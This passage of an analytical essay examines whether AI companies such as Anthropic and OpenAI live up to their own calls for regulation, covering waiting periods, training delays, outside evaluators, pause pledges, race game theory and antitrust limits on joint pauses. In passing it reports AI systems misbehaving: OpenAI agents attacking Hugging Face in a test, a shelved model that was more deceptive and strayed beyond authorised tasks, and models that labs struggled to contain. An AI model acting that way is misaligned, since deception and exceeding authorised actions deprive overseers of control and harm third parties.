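OpenAI set out its position on 9 September, three days before Amodei's second essay, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory national rules tied to what models can do, with common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. He said OpenAI would support state laws until Congress acts, and he endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to back. He also promised to work on shared industry standards "with or without government support".

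Lehane conceded that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules and that voluntary commitments were not enough. He said OpenAI had already begun monitoring everything its Astra model did, including the reasoning it writes out before answering, and that staff had to test whether the model behaved as intended before more of the company could use it. He also said OpenAI would slow or stop work on any system it could not make safe enough.

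Lehane was vaguer than Amodei about what the law should forbid. He wanted governments to decide when development should slow or stop, but he proposed no waiting period or other specific figure. Common Dreams found Amodei's November proposals more detailed, and more explicit about limits, than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. The gap between OpenAI's words and its conduct is smaller partly because its requests are less measurable and so easier to live up to.

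### Demands and conduct compared

| Company | What it asks the law to require | What it does already | Do rivals explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build later ones | Waits 14 days, and may extend this | To a large extent, though not why it chose 14 |
| Anthropic | Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | Yes |
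| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators with roughly employee-like access | Gives six outside staff such access, with exclusions | Only because it fears rivals will learn its methods |
| Anthropic | Official or licensed testing, with government power to block a model | Lets outside evaluators review its safety work | No, what is missing is a regulator |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of models for misaligned behaviour | Monitors all of Astra's activity | There is little gap |
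| OpenAI | Prompt notice to organisations whose systems its models break into, and reports of other serious incidents | Is developing a reporting framework | No, it can report incidents alone |
| OpenAI | Independent assessment of frontier models | Has promised to admit outside evaluators | No |
| OpenAI | Common standards for when to slow or stop | Promises to slow or stop if it cannot make a system safe enough | Yes for a common standard, no for a clear one of its own |

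The waiting period is the clearest case because the wait Anthropic calls for and the wait it follows are both stated as numbers. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen its wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

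*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much waits of different lengths would delay automation by AI. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. In the group's model, a 60 to 90 day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, but by these estimates Anthropic appears to have adopted more than a token part of its own proposal, roughly a quarter.

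If rivals are the only reason the wait is not longer, Anthropic could promise to wait 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google do. Anthropic would lose nothing if they refused, so the promise would be a fair test of that excuse. Even an open offer like this might be risky under American competition law, which is one reason Amodei wants the government to permit coordination.

People disagree far more about the training delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland calculated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime, though he suspected that his model slightly underestimated the effect. Both could be right, since a delay can set a company back considerably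 but hardly slow the technology. Amodei also said that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment before training began, and that the staff it freed had helped find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems. Those fixes are a better measure of the delay than its length. Anthropic needed no cooperation from rivals to make them, which raises the question of why it had left so many problems in place until then.

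The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic had meanwhile been improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Its researchers believed this was largely thanks to help from AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that Amodei made his September appeal while the assessment was under way. The finding means that Anthropic was adding to the problem he described. It doesn't show that he broke a promise, because he announced the waiting period and the training delay only afterwards.

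### How much access the evaluators have

Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, so it can't blame them if it falls short. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself.

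Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

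These terms are better than the ones Anthropic first wanted. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a right to redact can matter. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that this review had begun earlier and was separate from the embedded evaluators. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could show other developers how to go faster.

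McCandlish's reason is respectable and applies to any company that is ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz called the original promise excellent but thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which made a similar one, has fully kept it, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide. That seems fair, since the evaluators have received most of the access that Amodei promised, but the public has received rather less of what they learn. At present, the company decides which redactions are justified and chooses its evaluators. A statute could let a public body make the decision about redactions, though it would not remove the conflict between openness and secrecy.

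### Hypocrisy, marketing and sincerity

R. Jay Wallace argued in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010) that hypocrites lose the standing to blame others for what they do themselves. If Wallace is right, Anthropic lacks the standing to condemn a rival for waiting only 14 days. It can still propose a 60-day law, because the law would bind Anthropic too. A smoker can vote for a smoking ban without hypocrisy, as long as he doesn't ask for an exemption.

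Some critics think the proposals contain something close to an exemption. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that Amodei wants regulation by a network of institutions with ties to Anthropic, its investors and its founders. The New Republic's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who accuses Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere, who sees a cartel. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* includes, among the readings of the September essay, that it was a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share offering. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted both accusations when Amodei published the June essay.

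The usual reply is that a company that gives up money for safety probably means what it says, because restraint costs much more than talk. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely an insincere company would be to do the same. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic is sincere, and an 80 per cent chance that a sincere company would announce a six-week delay. If the delay costs little and improves the company's image, an insincere company might announce it 40 per cent of the time, and the observer's confidence should rise to 67 per cent. If the delay costs so much that only 10 per cent of insincere companies would go through with it, her confidence should rise to 89 per cent.

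Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to be ruinous, so it is fairly weak evidence of sincerity.

Amodei has offered better evidence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange between Amodei and the safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin listed Anthropic's inconsistencies, including its huge computing contracts and its heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, including strict biological filters, a delay to the Mythos model, a clash with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks circumstances forced several of them.

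The two lists are compatible. Anthropic spends money on safety and far more on staying ahead, as one would expect of a company that sincerely believes it can best raise standards from the lead. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Amodei is calling for a slower race while currently winning it.

We can learn more from how a company responds to a real bill than from a delay it announces itself. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* recalls that many oil companies supported a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce, while lobbying against rules that governments could pass. Anthropic's record is mixed. It supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. But the draft federal bill it circulated in October would have let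 the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to a Politico report quoted by Merchant (2026) in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*. In June, Amodei had asked for a power to block "unacceptable risks", which sounds much broader.

The draft would also have overridden significant parts of state law. By the end of November, perhaps in response to his critics, Amodei was asking for federal rules that states could exceed in most areas, and for no weakening of companies' liability. A supporter of regulation can follow his own proposals and still let the public down if what he drafts for Congress differs from what he asks for in an essay.

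### Believing that one's product could be catastrophic

The head of an AI company might oppose regulation on principle but privately think there is a 1 in 10 chance that his next model will escape control and kill a great many people. Being a libertarian wouldn't excuse him from taking precautions. He would owe the public as much care as an executive who has the same fear and wants a law. If anything, self-restraint would matter more for him because he rejects regulation, and the argument for leaving the danger to companies depends on their managing it.

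A call for regulation is therefore mainly evidence that the company thinks the danger is serious. The duty to take care comes from the danger and from what the company knows about it. Premise 6 removes an excuse without adding a separate obligation to obey the proposed law. A company also can't escape the duty by avoiding learning about the danger, because anyone who builds something that might be lethal has a duty to check whether it is.

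*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks people who dismiss the danger what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds. Leaders who already believe in the danger owe the public a reason for continuing to build AI. Amodei's reason is that the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small". Lifland replies that this would take many years of slower work and probably an international agreement. If Lifland is right, Amodei's promise to stop if AI could not be built safely would require far more than a 14-day wait.

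Some AI company employees share that doubt. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that both companies had struggled to contain or control these models in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. In July, staff at leading laboratories had published a letter saying that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September, described former colleagues who feel trapped because less scrupulous people will take their company's place if it stops, but they may contribute to enormous harm if it continues.

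An employee's fears don't establish what the company believes, and the staff who talk to reporters may not be typical. There is also some evidence against those fears, since METR agreed in October that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, although it questioned the company's methods. But its review covered the situation as of July, and the employees were talking about newer models that almost nobody outside the company has seen.

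Anthropic's pause on general releases does not settle the matter because, as the company told Axios, keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company cannot stop work every time one employee objects, but when many well-informed employees think a model is too dangerous, it can postpone wider use until someone who does not answer to its executives has examined their reasons. It would owe the public this delay and review even if it had opposed every AI bill.

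## Whether one company's restraint achieves anything while rivals continue

A company that postpones a dangerous model makes people safer from that model, but not from the models its rivals are building. If the delay lets a careless rival take the lead, people may be worse off overall.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company has a 60 per cent chance of being first to build an extremely powerful model, and a careless rival has the other 40 per cent. The chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent if the careful company is first and 5 per cent if the rival is, so the overall risk is 3.2 per cent. Then suppose the careful company stops for a year to improve its safeguards. The chance of catastrophe if it is first falls to 1 per cent, but its chance of being first drops to 20 per cent, and the overall risk rises to 4.2 per cent.

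The careful company would also lose influence. It would have less money for safety research and no frontier model to study. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's RSP, adds that the company in the lead can most credibly propose mutual restraint.

In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. OpenAI started one anyway, so the delay gained the public a few months at most. Amodei thinks it had "real commercial consequences", though he also credits it with setting the company's culture.

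But the same arithmetic can also support restraint. If the careful company made only the quickest and most useful fixes, it might still halve its own risk while its chance of being first fell only to 55 per cent. The overall risk would then be 2.8 per cent, lower than if it did nothing. The presence of rivals is therefore a much better reason to refuse a year's pause than to skip a quick safeguard.

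### Two games between two laboratories

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In both games below, two laboratories decide at the same time whether to restrain themselves or race. The numbers measure how good each result is for the laboratories.

| What the laboratories do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 4 each | 4 each |
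| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| One restrains itself and the other races | 0 for the restrained one, 5 for the racer | 0 for the restrained one, 3 for the racer |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 2, although both could have had 4 by holding back.

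The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Here racing alone pays only 3, perhaps because the laboratory fears the accident it might cause. Each laboratory now prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will do the same. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals 2 + p. Restraint is better when

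4p > 2 + p,

or when p is more than 2/3. Two laboratories that would both like to stop will therefore still race if each gives the other only an even chance of stopping.

A law that penalises racing changes the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 3 cuts the reward for racing alone from 5 to 2, and the reward for racing together from 2 to −1. Restraint then has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. A weaker penalty of 1.5 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which a laboratory holds back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back too. In the original stag hunt, even a mild law might be enough to secure restraint if it convinced each laboratory that the other would comply.

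Verification (checking that a rival has really stopped) solves the stag hunt without any penalty. It achieves nothing in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because a laboratory does best by racing while its rival holds back. It can help if the laboratories are able to retaliate. Suppose they agree to hold back for 12 months, and the agreement collapses as soon as one catches the other cheating. The monthly payoffs are 4 for each laboratory while both hold back, 5 for one that cheats undetected, and 2 for each after the agreement collapses. Keeping the agreement is worth 48 to each. A laboratory that cheats undetected for d months gets 5d + 2(12 − d), which is more than 48 only if d is greater than 8. Even inspections that took months to detect cheating would make it unprofitable, unless a lead of a few months could settle the race permanently.

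It is hard to tell whether AI companies are in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if the others did, or a prisoner's dilemma, where each would rather continue whatever the others do. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. Companies might make such statements in either situation, because in both they gain when rivals hold back. Karnofsky suspects that some companies just behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, and if he is right, inspections alone won't restrain them.

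The payoffs also leave out the effects on everyone except the two laboratories, so they can explain why a company keeps racing without showing that it is entitled to.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race among any number of teams, each of which chooses how careful to be. They made four main assumptions:

- Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ.
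- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. The number e, for enmity, measures how much it minds losing.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent.

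If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it took any more care, the second team would choose to take less and overtake it. When μ and e are both 1, two teams are on average 1/3 apart, so the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent instead of 50. Knowing more about each other makes the race more dangerous, because two teams that know they are almost level will drop almost all their precautions.

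The chance of disaster depends as much on enmity (e) as on the size of the lead. If the leader is ahead by 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent when e is 1, 40 per cent when e is 0.5, and zero when e is 0.3 or less. This is a problem for companies that justify racing by how bad a rival's victory would be. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He may be right about those states, but the more strongly each developer believes something similar about its rivals, the fewer precautions they will all take.

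In the model, a leader can use its lead to improve safety and still win, which supports Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead. The support for delay is weaker for a company that is level with its rivals.

In this model, however, only the winner's AI can do harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any company had won the race. If every laboratory's AI systems are dangerous during the race, a laboratory's precautions protect people even if it loses. The teams in the model also can't observe or copy one another's precautions, so the warning about information applies to publishing how capable an AI system is, not to letting inspectors check how carefully a company works.

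### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first RSP, in September 2023, included a system of safety levels that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Williams and Freund trace an exception to the promise through successive versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in 2024, was much looser. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

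Some outsiders recall employees repeatedly telling them that the RSP would hold Anthropic to its commitments even when it was tempted to break them. Karnofsky, who joined later, says that a voluntary pause was never a core aim, and he regrets that the policy gave that impression. Williams and Freund think many people took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. That seems a fair criticism, because a company that benefits from a reputation for binding itself should make sure people know it can still back out.

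Version 3.0 dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic cited the danger of letting less careful developers set the pace and the difficulty of knowing when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that a company that must pause once it declares a model dangerous has an incentive not to say so.

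Anthropic also blamed slow government action. It had expected that no single company could put some of the later safeguards in place alone, and had hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help. Instead, it wrote, safety discussions "have yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". Anthropic thus treated government inaction as a reason to promise less. This reasoning works for safeguards that need the state's help, such as protecting model weights from the best-equipped foreign intelligence services. It works less well for a pause, which a company can carry out alone, although it may lose a lot by doing so.

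Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report if the company goes ahead partly because a model adds little to the risk that rivals already create. The goals are not binding, but outsiders can check some of them. One was to build a method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that did at least as well as hundreds of outside testers. Anthropic met it on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Goals like this may well produce useful work, but they don't specify when the company would stop.

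In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change before breaking the old rule in practice. But he argues that the change broke promises people had relied on, and so made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. That is a serious harm in a stag hunt, where restraint depends on each side believing the other. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding the new reports.

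Williams and Freund nevertheless came to prefer the new policy to two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and actually paused, which would have meant falling behind, or kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also suggest unconditional promises that Anthropic could have kept, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. Anthropic could also have pledged to pause for a fixed and fairly short time, as an option between an open-ended pause and none.

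Commentators also disagree about how others would interpret a pause. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted governments to act. When Anthropic released version 3.0, Karnofsky had thought that, in the politics of early 2026, a company that paused alone would just look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. The mood had changed by November, when Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks and its share price rose.

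Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July without restoring the pledge. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews. Version 3.4, from July, requires Anthropic to disclose in general terms when it redacts a public report, but lets it share the full text with as few as 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance.

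Version 3.4 also clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would cross it if AI capabilities as a whole advanced at double their earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier is close to this, but it covered only well-specified tasks. Even if Anthropic crossed the threshold, its promises to delay would still depend on its lead or on what its rivals were doing.

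OpenAI has had a similar exception since April 2025, when it revised its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the rival. The clause is better than Anthropic's 2024 exception in one respect, because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

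### "Someone else will do it"

Both companies' exceptions rely on the old defence that one's own actions make no difference, which the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined 100 villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans, and 100 armed bandits. One week each bandit steals a different villager's lunch. The next week each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, although no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover concluded that we should count tiny harms as fractions of the total, so the bandits are no less guilty in the second week.

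Glover treated replacement as a separate problem. If a scientist turns down a job developing chemical weapons, someone else may take it and do the same work. Glover accepted that this defence of taking the job can have some force when the outcome really would be the same. He distrusted people who refuse only to avoid doing wrong themselves, while ignoring the consequences. But he also thought people who use the defence tend to overlook side effects, including the example they set.

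The defence that someone else would do the work anyway depends on a replacement stepping in, and for an AI company there often isn't one. When a weapons scientist quits, another fills the job, so the number of weapons scientists stays the same. OpenAI and Google already build frontier models, so if Anthropic stopped, there would be one fewer set of weights to steal and one fewer company whose agents might escape. The defence is stronger for market share and leadership, because Anthropic's customers would go elsewhere and pay for a rival's research, and some other company would be ahead.

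Glover's point about example also applies to the calculation at the start of this section, where a year's pause raised the overall risk because the rival stayed as careless as before. If the pause or the resulting safeguards led the rival to cut its own risk from 5 per cent to below 3.75 per cent, the overall risk would fall.

Amodei calls this process a "race to the top". He says he asks recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. By his account, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

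Rivals have adopted precautions that Anthropic adopted first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, and 11 companies besides Anthropic now have such a framework. Some rivals have also installed filters against biological weapons. When Amodei promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, Altman announced that OpenAI would do something similar, according to Income Magazine's *Şeful Anthropic cere încetinirea dezvoltării AI*.

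Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit for the frameworks. The British government asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised frameworks at the Seoul summit the following May. The example of the evaluators is clearer, since Altman responded to a specific proposal almost at once.

All of these measures demand far less of a company than a long pause would, so they are poor evidence that rivals would copy a pause. Rivals also copy capabilities. Amodei says Anthropic can do more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, but admits that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. He points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can also set an example from second place. The race to the top therefore gives a company good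 reason to publish its safeguards, but much less reason to build the most powerful model.

### What restraint cost in 2026

Delay is expensive because a frontier model doesn't stay at the frontier for long. Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that companies recover much of the cost of training in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. Suppose a company plans to release a model 16 weeks before its rival's next release. If it launches six weeks late, it loses 37.5 per cent of that period, unless the rival also launches six weeks late, in which case it loses none.

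The American lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Amodei, as WPXI reported, and American companies are even closer to one another. A six-week standstill would therefore use up about 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China if Chinese developers continued at full speed. Anthropic wrote in a paper on competition with China that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model intelligence. American developers could hold back for several weeks without losing their lead, but probably not for several years.

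OpenAI stopped work more than once. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI has not published an estimate of how far its second pause, in September, set it back against competitors. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited only a month or two longer for a new model.

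OpenAI gave up little by keeping a deceptive model from the public, but it did so without knowing whether its rivals would do the same. Altman said in September that, with so much happening in safety, it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". Anthropic held its own share offering in November and raised $81 billion.

In April Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, a cost that is hard to measure, but the plan could work even if rivals built similar models within months, because defenders needed only a head start. Step (c) leaves out this kind of restraint, whose benefit doesn't depend on rivals stopping.

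*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. They can't spend the same hours making the next model more powerful. Their work lowers the risk from Anthropic's models regardless of what OpenAI does, and rivals can copy whatever these staff publish.

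In 2026, then, both companies could delay for weeks and still compete at the frontier. Their experience is weak evidence of what a year's delay would do, because a year is longer than the usual lead over any competitor.

### Agreeing to slow down together

Coordinated restraint could provide most of the safety of a long pause without giving a rival the lead. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) notes critics' objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. Each company could stop its own work without government help, but it could not make its rivals stop.

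Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a detailed scheme for pausing together in 2023. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger and resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise this:

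1. Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure.
2. The companies sign an agreement with one another.
3. Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses.
4. A law requires the pauses.

The scheme has an advantage over a general slowdown, because companies stop only when someone has found a specific danger. Its weakness is that it depends on evaluators finding the danger. Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous biological tests suggests that companies could spend months arguing over whether a model had failed.

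OpenAI has proposed a different trigger. On 22 November Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He based the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reading a passage assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. If it typically gives the correct one a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10. Better predictions lower the perplexity, so improving to 1 in 5 would reduce it to 5.

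International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that Pachocki did not specify what developers would have to achieve before crossing a limit, or who would check. Altman connected the idea to the White House accord, whose signatories had agreed to develop common standards, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. On 30 November Altman and Brockman wrote that the conditions for passing the first limit should focus on whether people can monitor the models. OpenAI also published its own perplexity figures over time, although competitors could learn from them.

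Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push laboratories toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error at tasks. That training can make a model much better at writing software or running a long project without making it better at predicting text, so a company could keep to the limit and still build a far more dangerous model.

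Kaplan's objection is strong because a limit that companies can get around gives each of them little reason to trust the others. Pachocki did propose using other measurements alongside perplexity, and two fierce competitors have now published comparable figures, which is more than most calls for coordination have achieved. In the racing model, though, sharing information about capability without agreeing on a limit would make things worse.

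Antitrust law may prevent such an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms. But they usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification, and Felstead warns that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output. Losing defendants pay three times the damage they caused. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

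Even if a court did weigh the benefits, a safety defence might fail. In 1978 an engineers' professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but few company lawyers would want to spend years in court testing this.

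The legal risk varies with the version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. A company that pauses by its own decision has made no agreement, so it faces little risk. A signed pact between competitors carries the most risk. Contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The features that would make a pact work, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

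Anthropic has asked regulators which kinds of safety coordination the law allows, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). By the end of June 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC had opened a public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead reported no antitrust exemption for AI laboratories. The White House accord doesn't provide one either, because a president's signature on a voluntary statement can't stop states or private parties from suing.

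Felstead is right to oppose a general exemption. A handful of companies allowed to agree on when to release products could also use that permission to keep prices high and newcomers out. Congress has allowed narrower arrangements before. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Defense Production Act protected medical suppliers who coordinated under an agreement that the government sponsored and supervised. A similar arrangement for AI could cover safety tests and the pauses that follow a failure, but not prices or customers. A law that required every developer to stop at the same threshold would largely remove the problem, because companies that stop to comply with a law are not conspiring with each other.

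In June, OpenAI similarly wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, as quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But antitrust law does not stop a company from pausing on its own, publishing its safeguards or admitting inspectors. A company that wants to go further can ask the Justice Department, through an existing procedure, whether it would challenge a proposed agreement.

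## Whether self-restraint speeds or delays legislation

A company that wants Congress to pass binding rules for every AI developer has to consider how its own restraint affects the chance that Congress will do so. Crowding out occurs when voluntary action lowers support for binding rules or the chance that legislators pass them. If the effect is large, a company's restraint could make people safer this year but leave them without a law for the next decade.

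Suppose a senator hears that Anthropic has delayed its next model and let in outside evaluators. She may decide that the companies are handling the problem and turn to other issues. Voters who read the same news may stop calling her office. But the news could also help her pass a bill. When lobbyists tell her that outside evaluation is impossible, she can point to a company that already allows it. That company can support the bill because it would have to change little to comply, and its support would divide the industry. Her staff can also adapt procedures that engineers have already tried.

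### Doing just enough to forestall a law

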